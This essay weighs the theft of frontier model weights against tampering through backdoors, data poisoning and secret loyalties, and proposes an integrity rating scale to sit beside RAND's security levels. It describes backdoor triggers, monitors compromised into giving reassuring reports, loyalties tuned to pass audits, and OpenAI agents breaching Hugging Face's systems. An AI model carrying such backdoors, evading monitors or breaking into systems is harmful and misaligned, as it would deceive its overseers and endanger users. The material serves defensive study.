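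Judging by public cases alone, insiders would rank as the leading tampering threat. The ByteDance case involved an intern, and xAI blamed an employee for at least one of the changes to Grok's prompt. There is no confirmed public case of a state altering a frontier model. But a company can more easily identify its own employee than it can a foreign intelligence service, so public cases probably understate tampering by states. The categories also overlap, because a state can recruit an insider.

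AI systems should rank higher as a tampering threat than they did early in 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents broke into the company's systems that July, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agents were OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. These incidents show that AI agents can reach systems where they could tamper with models, but they are not evidence that the agents wanted to do so.

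The rating for terrorists seems high. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to rely on crude poisoning of public datasets, which costs little to try. But the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues only made models produce gibberish, and training a model to behave in ways more useful to an attacker may take far more poisoned documents. Better AI hacking tools could change this by giving small groups abilities that once required a state's resources.

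Banerjee and Aarne consider one way criminals could profit from tampering. Someone could bias a model in favour of certain shares, buy them, and wait for investors to follow its advice. But the criminal couldn't predict how far the advice would move prices, and regulators watch for unusual trading. Extortion might be more practical. A gang that had broken into a developer's systems could claim to have altered a checkpoint and demand money to reveal which one. A developer without trustworthy records would struggle to disprove the claim, so the gang wouldn't need a working backdoor.

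The motive for copying is easier to document. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require stealing the weights. But a company willing to do this at such a scale would presumably find the weights valuable too.

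### The case for putting theft first

Theft of leading models is better documented than tampering. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The source of a leak also becomes harder to identify as more people get access, according to the *Model weight leak* entry in PromptRiskDB, a database of AI risks.

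Theft is also lucrative because the thief avoids the cost of training. By RAND's figures for training and running GPT-4, the $78 million it cost to train the model would cover generating more than 15 trillion tokens with a stolen copy. The thief also finds out immediately whether the copy works.

A tamperer has to wait, and may get nothing if later training undoes the tampering. Banerjee points out that backdoors also trade reach against secrecy. A model that adds security flaws to all American code would affect many people, but testers would quite plausibly notice before release. A model that adds them only when the text "var_47" appears is much harder to catch, but it endangers only code containing that text. A spy could plant the text in a chosen company's code, but a spy who can edit that code has less need for a backdoor.

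Training a model to act on a secret loyalty only in the intended cases also takes work. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their loyal model without examples of when to refuse. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they report that this version encouraged extreme acts for the wrong politician in 19% of test conversations, compared with at most 1% for the versions trained with such examples. An attacker who left out these examples would make the loyalty easier to notice.

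Customers can also partly protect themselves from tampering by checking one developer's model against another's, but buying from several developers does not help prevent theft.

### Defenders' advantages against secret loyalties

A secret loyalty that someone plants in a model is in some ways easier for a developer to defend against than bad goals the model develops by accident. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on models that hide their goals, explains that an attacker has to get something into the developer's data, code or files, and the developer can restrict access to these. If the attacker succeeds, the attack may leave traces in the logs or the data. In an earlier exercise, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had planted it.

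The attacker also has a job, a reputation or their freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment may deter them, whereas it cannot deter a training process that produces a bad goal by accident.

Attackers also face problems that defenders could exploit. They need a way to confirm that the loyalty took hold, and a defender might discover the same test. A loyalty planted nine months into a year of training has to survive the remaining three months. Planting it at the end avoids this problem only briefly, because developers keep updating models after release.

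A loyalty must also have a beneficiary, and the list of plausible ones is limited. Senior officials in a few governments and the heads of leading AI companies might come to about 25 names, and adding every insider who can influence training might bring the list to 2,000. Testing the longer list with 1,000 conversations per name would take 2 million conversations, which a large developer could still run. However, knowing the beneficiary improved detection only modestly in Lamerton and Roger's tests.

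Testers could instead impersonate the beneficiary. A loyal model that takes instructions needs a way to recognise the beneficiary, such as a password or a fact that only the beneficiary would know. If testers can imitate that person convincingly, the model may reveal its loyalty. However, according to the essay, a competent attacker would train the model to resist the more obvious versions of this test.

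Unlike an accidental process, an attacker can also learn which audits the developer uses, then use their own computers to revise the model's loyalty until it passes. The essay suggests that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of losing control of the AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. Deterrence is weaker against foreign agents, whom the developer's government may be unable to prosecute.

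These arguments compare loyalties with accidental misalignment, so they don't establish that tampering is easier to prevent than theft. A developer can restrict entry points and threaten punishment in both cases. After discovering tampering, the developer can remove the culprit's access, throw away the poisoned data and train again, but it can't get a stolen copy back. The defenders' advantage in recovering from tampering is another reason to put theft first.

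### The case for giving tampering equal weight

An altered model reaches everyone who already relies on the original. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support military targeting and automate work in national laboratories. Altering the version in use might give an attacker influence over that work, which stealing a copy of the weights doesn't.

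The harm may also build up for a long time before anyone notices. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese agents poisoning a popular coding model in 2028 so that it writes subtle flaws into American software. When the developer finds out nine months later, it can withdraw the model in a day, but banks and government agencies can no longer tell which of their code is safe and end up rewriting years of work. Banerjee doubts that such a broad backdoor would get through testing, but the clean-up problem would be similar for any coding model whose flaws went unnoticed for that long.

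A narrow backdoor could affect more agents than its trigger reaches directly if those agents exchange messages. Banerjee describes a "viral" version, in which one triggered agent passes the trigger to others built on the same model. Banerjee hasn't fully tested this, but it would weaken the trade-off between reach and secrecy.

Tampering can also disable the developer's safeguards. According to the same research agenda, an attacker with access to training could compromise the model that monitors the main one. The developer would then see reassuring reports from a monitor that failed to flag the behaviour it was supposed to catch. The agenda recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

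A loyal model might need little power of its own if its beneficiary is powerful. If the beneficiary is a chief executive, for example, the model can suggest actions that the beneficiary is already entitled to take. A thief with a stolen model has to arrange any help from a powerful person separately.

### An expected-harm example with invented numbers

The expected harm from an attack is roughly

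E = p × h × m

where p is the chance that it succeeds in a given year, h the harm it does each month, and m the number of months the harm lasts. All the values below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

Suppose theft has a 5% chance of success and, if it succeeds, does 10 units of harm a month for 12 months, until anyone can download a model as good as the stolen one. Tampering has a 2% chance of success, because a working change is harder to make. If it succeeds, it does 20 units of harm a month, because it reaches more people, but lasts only six months, until the developer replaces the model. The expected harm is then 6 units for theft and 2.4 for tampering, so theft is 2.5 times worse.

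That assumes the replacement model is clean. Let q be the chance that an altered model passes the change to its successor without anyone noticing. The change then lasts for 1/(1 − q) models on average, so

m = 6 / (1 − q)

| Attack | p | h | m | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 5% | 10 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Tampering, q = 0 | 2% | 20 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Tampering, q = 0.6 | 2% | 20 | 15 | 6.0 |
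| Tampering, q = 0.8 | 2% | 20 | 30 | 12.0 |

Tampering overtakes theft when q passes 0.6. It would also do so if its chance of success rose above 5%, or its monthly harm above 50 units. But q deserves particular attention because its effect has no upper limit. At 0.95, the change would last ten years on average.

There seems to be no published estimate of q for a frontier model. The subliminal learning experiments suggest that models can pass on simple traits, but several poisoning experiments found that clean training weakens a planted behaviour. If AI systems do more of the training of their successors, q will probably rise, because an altered model would have more chances to preserve the change deliberately.

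The formula works poorly for sudden disasters. If a theft also had a 5% chance of leading to a 2,000-unit catastrophe, such as a deadly pandemic, its expected harm would rise by 5 units to 11, and q would have to pass about 0.78 to reverse the order. But tampering can carry the same risk. Banerjee describes a backdoor that removes all of a model's safeguards when someone enters a password, which would give that person much of what a thief gets.

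### How each threat makes the other worse

The example also treats theft and tampering as separate events, although theft can help an attacker tamper. Someone with a stolen copy can privately test whether changes would pass likely audits. PromptRiskDB notes that leaked weights make various attacks easier on systems that use the same model. Subliminal learning may be one such attack, because it usually needs a shared base model, which a thief would have. Preventing theft therefore also gives a developer some protection against tampering.

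Tampering can lead to theft too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got in with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processed uploads, and then reached internal datasets and credentials. In May 2026, an attack on TanStack, a widely used open-source library, reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had taken intellectual property or compromised production systems. An altered coding agent inside a developer's network could be more dangerous than an altered library if it had permission to change the controls on outgoing data.

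Secrecy can help or harm integrity. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential, because attackers who don't know how a filter works will find it harder to get poison past it. Keeping audit methods secret helps for the same reason. But outside auditors who can't see the filters or the training data have to rely mostly on the model's answers, which are weak evidence about whether it has a narrow loyalty. Secrecy also protects an executive who has tampered with the model.

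A developer could partly resolve this conflict by giving a few vetted auditors full access and publishing only hashes of the filters, datasets and test plans. The hashes would give outsiders nothing useful for an attack, and the developer couldn't later show the auditors a different version without anyone noticing. The auditors would become targets for thieves, so they would need security close to the developer's.

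### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has no secret weights to steal, so the main concern is integrity. After the July breach, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker assurance than confirming that every file matches its publisher's signature. Such signatures would let users check their own copies without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

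Publishing a model's weights makes some kinds of tampering easier to detect. Thousands of people may have the original files, so a swapped version would have a different hash from theirs. Anyone can scan the weights for simple backdoors, and a cautious user can keep an older version. None of this helps much if the developer released a poisoned model, because all the copies will match.

A poisoned open-weight release also can't be recalled. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't delete the copies on other people's computers or repair the models built from them. The harm is as hard to reverse as a theft and may reach as many people as tampering with a commercial service.

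Hugging Face's own investigation depended on such a model. Its staff first tried commercial frontier models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Running it locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. If someone had altered that copy of GLM-5.2 to overlook certain commands, Hugging Face could have missed part of the breach.

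## How integrity could be graded alongside confidentiality

Nobody has published a scale for protection against tampering with frontier models that is comparable to RAND's levels for theft. But several organisations already grade integrity, or something close to it, for government databases, industrial equipment, software and AI.

### Existing schemes

A US federal standard from NIST rates possible damage separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the ratings can differ widely. NIST gives the example of a power plant that supplies a large military base. The plant's sensor readings aren't secret, so their confidentiality rating is "not applicable". False or missing readings could be disastrous, so integrity and availability are both rated "high". NIST allows "not applicable" only for confidentiality, so every kind of information gets an integrity rating. A system that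 holds several kinds of information takes the highest confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings among them. By the same method, an open-weight model that hospitals rely on might rate "not applicable" for confidentiality and "high" for integrity.

These ratings measure how bad a breach would be. NIST (2004) described them as the starting point for choosing security controls. A model with a "high" integrity rating needs strong integrity protection, but the rating doesn't show whether the developer has provided it, so someone still has to check.

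IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, grades a system's protection separately on seven basic requirements, including system integrity, data confidentiality and resource availability. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against highly motivated attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. The owner of a chemical plant might aim for level 3 on integrity and only level 1 on confidentiality, then compare these targets with the levels the plant has achieved.

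SLSA, the software scheme that RAND uses in its SL4 benchmark, grades the record of how a developer turned source code into a finished program. According to *Build*, SLSA's overview of its levels, L1 requires only that this record exists. The record helps to catch mistakes but is trivial to forge. At L2, the build platform generates and signs the record, which exposes any tampering that happens after the build and should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At L3, the platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the code being built, which should put forgery beyond most attackers.

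A training run resembles a software build, with the weights as the finished program. At SLSA's Build L3, a researcher's training code couldn't reach the key that signs checkpoints, so the researcher couldn't use that key to sign a checkpoint made elsewhere. But the run's record would look just as good if the run had used poisoned data. SLSA version 1.2 has a separate track for source code, which covers the code's history and whether controls were enforced continuously, but that track wouldn't detect poisoned data either.

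CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for signing models. At the first, a developer signs the model as a sealed file. At the second, the model's signature also links to the signatures of the earlier models and other components used to build it. The third adds signed statements about how the developer made the model and what properties it has, so that a customer's software can automatically reject a model that breaks the customer's rules. A company at the third level may still have gaps in its records if it builds on models from partners at the first. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about data, code and security scans to the files they describe, which suggests that few have reached the third level.

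The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for those that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. The first of its twelve chapters covers the integrity of training data.

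*C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, apparently a draft of OWASP's third chapter, grades integrity requirements by level. Level 1 requires developers to sign model weights and check the signatures when loading them. Level 2 requires them to sign reward models, and level 3 requires a second person's approval to start fine-tuning. A product could therefore meet the draft's level-1 requirements even if its signed weights were trained with an altered reward model.

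*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Spend a few weeks testing one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Spend months examining samples of logs and training data, and check that the deployed model is the one they audited | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
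| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and verifiable training records | Compromised monitoring systems or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with unannounced inspections and destructive tests of sample chips | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, the last two only if significant investment began soon. An AAL describes the audit rather than the company, so an AAL-3 audit could give outsiders good reason to believe that a company's security was terrible.

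Forethought sorts developers into three groups, Plans A, B and C, to decide what research would help each. Under Plan C, a developer audits its finished models but can't reliably stop someone from swapping them afterwards. Under Plan B, it also prevents swaps. Under Plan A, it does both and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Better detection does little for a developer in Plan C, because an attacker can install an unaudited model.

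That is a good argument for preventing swaps early. But Forethought calls its proposal a rough research note, and the percentages are one author's judgement.

### What a level could measure

The numbers in these schemes look alike but measure different things:

| Scheme | What a higher level means |
|---|---|
| NIST's impact ratings | A breach would do more harm |
| IEC 62443 | The system resists a more capable attacker |
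| SLSA's build levels | The build record is harder to forge |
| CoSAI's signing levels | Signed records cover more of the model's history |
| OWASP's levels | The developer has more controls in place |
| AI Assurance Levels | The auditors have better evidence |
| Forethought's plans, from C to A | The developer has closed more routes to tampering |

The harm that tampering could cause determines how much protection a model needs. A scale could grade the model's existing protection by the strength of the attacker the developer can resist, the share of the pipeline the developer has protected, or the strength of the evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

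Grading integrity by type of attacker would match RAND's levels and tell a developer which attackers it could expect to keep out. But poisoned web text is hard to fit into such a scale. An attacker could poison part of a public image dataset for about $60, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur, and nobody can reliably detect well-made poison. Developers would therefore struggle to show that they had reached even the lowest level if it required resisting every attack an amateur could attempt. The scale could leave out web text, but then a developer at the highest level might still be vulnerable to an amateur.

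Such a level would also be hard to verify. RAND relied on experts' estimates of how likely each attack was to succeed. For tampering, experts would have far fewer known cases to learn from, and a developer that had never found a backdoor might have missed one.

The share of the pipeline that a developer has protected is much easier to measure, but a percentage can be misleading. A developer could meet 180 of OWASP's 191 requirements, or 94%, but if the missing 11 include signing the reward model, an attacker can target that model. A percentage would also give developers a reason to meet the easiest requirements first. It makes more sense to list everything that could affect the released model and let the worst-protected item set the overall level.

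This rule is harsh, since one forgotten filtering script could leave a developer at the bottom of the scale after years of work. SLSA avoids a similar problem by grading source code and builds on separate tracks so that, according to its *Security levels*, progress in one aspect of security can be recognised without waiting for an unrelated one. However, the parts of a training pipeline are closely related. An altered reward model affects the weights however well the developer protects the weights file.

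A developer could get credit for partial progress if assessors rated each item and also reported the lowest rating as the overall result. But publishing the individual ratings would show attackers where the developer is weakest. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full audit report to boards, and sometimes regulators, with only a summary for outsiders. The same arrangement would work here, with the overall rating public and the individual ratings confidential.

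An assessor can test a grade based on evidence, for example by trying to load an altered file or by repeating part of the training and comparing the result. But strong evidence may support only a narrow claim. If a vendor's data contained a backdoor, a perfect record would prove that the weights came from that data, but not that the data was harmless. Stronger evidence also requires more copies and more people with access, which makes theft easier.

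Evidence still seems the best basis for an integrity scale, because a developer has more control over what it can prove than over who attacks it. The assessor would have to check the whole pipeline and state which attacks remain possible.

### An illustrative five-step scale

The scale below, INT1 to INT5, is an illustration. Nobody has adopted or tested it, and the numbers in the tests are examples. It applies to every item that could change a released model or the decision to release it, including datasets, filters, training code, reward models, checkpoints, safety tests, system prompts and the deployed weights. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and an item that doesn't meet INT1 is rated INT0.

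| Step | Condition | Test | Who could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT1 | A register lists every item in use, with its hash and owner | A full scan finds nothing that is missing from the register or has a different hash | Anyone who can edit both an item and the register |
| INT2 | Training jobs and servers reject anything without a valid signature | An assessor changes one byte in a copy of each kind of item, and every attempt to load a copy fails | Someone entitled to sign |
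| INT3 | Nobody can change an item alone | People in every role with write access, executives included, try to make a harmless change alone; all fail, and someone they don't manage gets a report | Two people working together, or one whose poison passes review |
| INT4 | The training record reproduces the model | Outside auditors repeat all the fine-tuning and a random tenth of pre-training, and every hash matches | Anyone whose poison is in the recorded data or code |
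| INT5 | Auditors can find tampering that they don't know about in advance | Independent attackers tamper with 59 small training runs; auditors identify all 59 and flag none of 59 clean ones | Anyone with an attack that the testers didn't try |

INT1 will mostly catch carelessness, much like SLSA's L1, but without a register nobody can tell whether the later tests are complete. INT2 prevents the simple swap that makes Forethought's Plan C so weak. Its test has to use the real loading software, because a policy requiring signatures doesn't help if a server will still run an unsigned file.

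An INT3 assessment also tests what people can do, rather than what the rules require. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process for changes to Grok's system prompt. An assessor who only read the policy would have passed the company, but asking an engineer to try changing the prompt without review would probably have shown that the process could be bypassed.

INT4 is expensive but may be achievable. In the largest published test of exact replay, recording slowed fine-tuning by roughly 10%, though nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier-scale run. Replaying a random tenth of training would probably miss a single altered segment of pre-training. However, an attacker would first have to get past the signed checkpoints and two-person approvals, which INT4 keeps from the earlier steps.

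The number 59 in the INT5 test comes from a simple calculation. If auditors missed 5% of such tampering, and the runs were independent, their chance of finding all 59 cases would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence that they miss less than 5% of the kinds of tampering in the test. The clean runs stop auditors from passing by flagging everything. At an assumed $10,000 for each small model, the 118 runs would cost about $1.2 million.

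### Whether anyone could reach the top step

INT5 may be unattainable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can find. That proof doesn't cover large language models, but auditors have also missed narrow loyalties that researchers planted in language models. Passing the test would show only that a developer's auditors could find 59 particular cases in small models. The same tampering might be harder to find in a frontier model.

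Leaving the top step empty would show customers that nobody can yet confirm that a model is free of backdoors. If the scale stopped at INT4, they might assume that a model with the top rating had none. Critics could reasonably object that a step nobody can reach will discourage developers, or that companies will press for an easier test until the rating means little. But there are precedents for such a step. Brundage and colleagues included two levels that weren't yet feasible, and RAND asks only that a claim to SL5 be plausible.

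The INT5 test could use the strongest attacks from experiments that Forethought has proposed. In these experiments, a team of defenders would commit to a set of methods, and a team of attackers would get more and more freedom until it succeeded. The attackers might first be allowed to add poisoned data at any point in training, then to tune the poison against the defenders' methods, and then to inspect the model's weights midway through training. Once an attack succeeded, the defenders would improve their methods and the contest would start again.

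The order of the steps is another problem. A lone outsider who publishes a poisoned web page needs no access to the developer, yet might succeed against a developer at INT4, while an insider with full access might fail. This makes INT1 to INT4 a poor guide to how strong an attacker the developer can resist. Filtering web text also earns no credit until INT5, so a developer that cared only about its rating might neglect its filters. One remedy would be to measure how much planted poison each filter catches and report the figure beside the rating. This would also fit the SL5 draft, in which Thiergart and colleagues require developers to screen outside data even though detection is unreliable.

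### Rating an invented developer

Imagine a developer that meets RAND's SL4, including the cap on data leaving its servers. An assessor then rates its integrity:

| Item | What the assessor finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Two people must sign, and servers reject anything else | INT3 |
| Training code | Two people must sign each version | INT3 |
| Fine-tuning data | Training jobs check signatures, but any of 40 employees can sign alone | INT2 |
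| System prompt | Servers check signatures, but one engineer can sign a new version | INT2 |
| Pre-training data | The hashes are on the register, but training jobs don't check them | INT1 |
| Safety tests | The hashes are on the register, but the test software doesn't check them | INT1 |
| Reward model | It sits on a shared research drive and isn't on the register | INT0 |

The overall result is SL4 for confidentiality and INT0 for integrity. Anyone who can write to the shared drive could replace the reward model. In the next training run, the main model would learn from the false scores, and two people would then sign its weights without knowing about the tampering. The limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't involve taking weights out of the building.

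If a regulator averaged the two ratings to get a single number, this developer would get (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. A second developer with SL1 and INT3 would also get (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Although their averages match, a bank that relies on a model's answers should prefer the second developer, other things being equal, while a government worried about thieves using a model to make weapons should prefer the first.

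The average would also mislead the developers about what to improve. The first developer could reach INT1, and raise its average to 2.5, with a day's paperwork to put the reward model on the register. It could get the same 2.5 by moving from SL4 to SL5, which might take years and require a new data centre. The average would count these as equal improvements, even though the paperwork would close a more obvious gap on this scale.

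Taking the higher rating would be worse, because the developer would score 4 despite its integrity problem. US agencies do use the highest of NIST's three ratings as a system's overall impact level, but those ratings measure possible harm, so using the highest leads to more protection. The developer's ratings measure the protection itself, so using the highest would hide the weakest part.

The lower of the two ratings is the safest single number, but developers of open-weight models would score near zero however carefully they protected the model's integrity. They have no reason to stop people from copying weights they publish. With separate ratings, an assessor could mark confidentiality as not applicable, as NIST did for the power plant's sensor readings.

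### When a rating expires

An integrity rating can become out of date when the developer makes a change, such as adding a data source, moving to a new cluster or giving more people the right to sign. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. At AAL-3, a certification would lapse automatically after a significant change, and auditors would monitor the company continuously to detect such changes.

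New attack research can also make a rating out of date, but which steps it affects depends on the attack. A new way of poisoning data could invalidate INT5 if the auditors' methods failed against it, but INT1 and INT2 would remain valid because it wouldn't make a hash any easier to forge. Hardware research can affect the lower steps. Researchers have flipped bits in some graphics processors' memory even with error correction on, so a server could check a signature correctly and then run altered weights.

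Every rating should therefore include its date, the version of the scale and a list of the attacks tested. OWASP already recommends quoting the version number with each requirement, because the numbering can change. When someone published a relevant new attack, the developer could have, say, 90 days to repeat the test before losing the rating. Without such a delay, a company might discourage its own researchers from publishing attacks that would make it lose its rating.

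Customers need to know when a rating no longer applies to the model they are using. Under the draft OWASP chapter, a level-2 customer would reassess security before continuing high-risk work with a hosted model that had changed. At level 3, the customer's system would stop, or wait for explicit approval, if the provider didn't reveal enough to identify the model. A provider could make these checks easier by sending customers the current rating and the hash of the deployed weights whenever either changed. Customers would still have to trust that the servers were running those weights, unless they could check the servers' attestation.

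### The cost to research

Two-person approval could slow research badly if it applied to everything. Suppose 200 researchers each start five experiments a day and each approval takes three minutes. Approvals would then take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. Those reviewers would probably stop reading carefully within a few days.

Most of these experiments will never affect a released model. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that data, code and models would have to pass before entering a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. Researchers could work freely outside that environment, but to use a result in a release, they would rerun the work inside it with registered data and signed code. If 20 runs a day passed through the gate, approvals would take one hour instead of 50.

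But repeating work uses computing power, and the gate wouldn't protect the experiments outside it. A saboteur could still plant a bug that made a good training method look useless, and the team would never bring that method to the gate. A developer that took this threat seriously could also check a random sample of failed experiments, though this would cause some delay.

Outside assessment adds to the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. These sums are small beside a frontier developer's training costs, but they could be prohibitive for a small team that releases an open-weight model. That team could still keep a register and sign its files with free tools, which would meet much of what INT1 and INT2 require, and anyone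 who downloaded the model could check the signature.

### One standard with two ratings

A separate integrity scale might split work that a single standard could combine. Vetting staff, isolating networks and requiring two people to approve changes all help against both thieves and tamperers, so two standards would mean checking many of the same controls twice. The standards could also conflict on saved checkpoints, which help auditors but also thieves. Someone responsible for both confidentiality and integrity has to decide how many checkpoints to keep and who may open them.

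A single standard can have separate ratings, as NIST's standard and IEC 62443 do. SLSA once had a single set of four levels that covered both source code and builds. Its maintainers removed the source requirements in version 1.0 to concentrate on builds, then brought source back in version 1.2 as a separate track. One stated advantage of tracks is that adding one doesn't invalidate the levels people have already reached. Integrity ratings could be added to RAND's scheme in the same way, without changing what SL1 to SL5 mean for theft.

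The same assessors could then examine a developer once and give it two ratings. A company might advertise only the better one, so customers and regulators should insist on seeing both together. The hypothetical developer would then have to describe itself as SL4/INT0.
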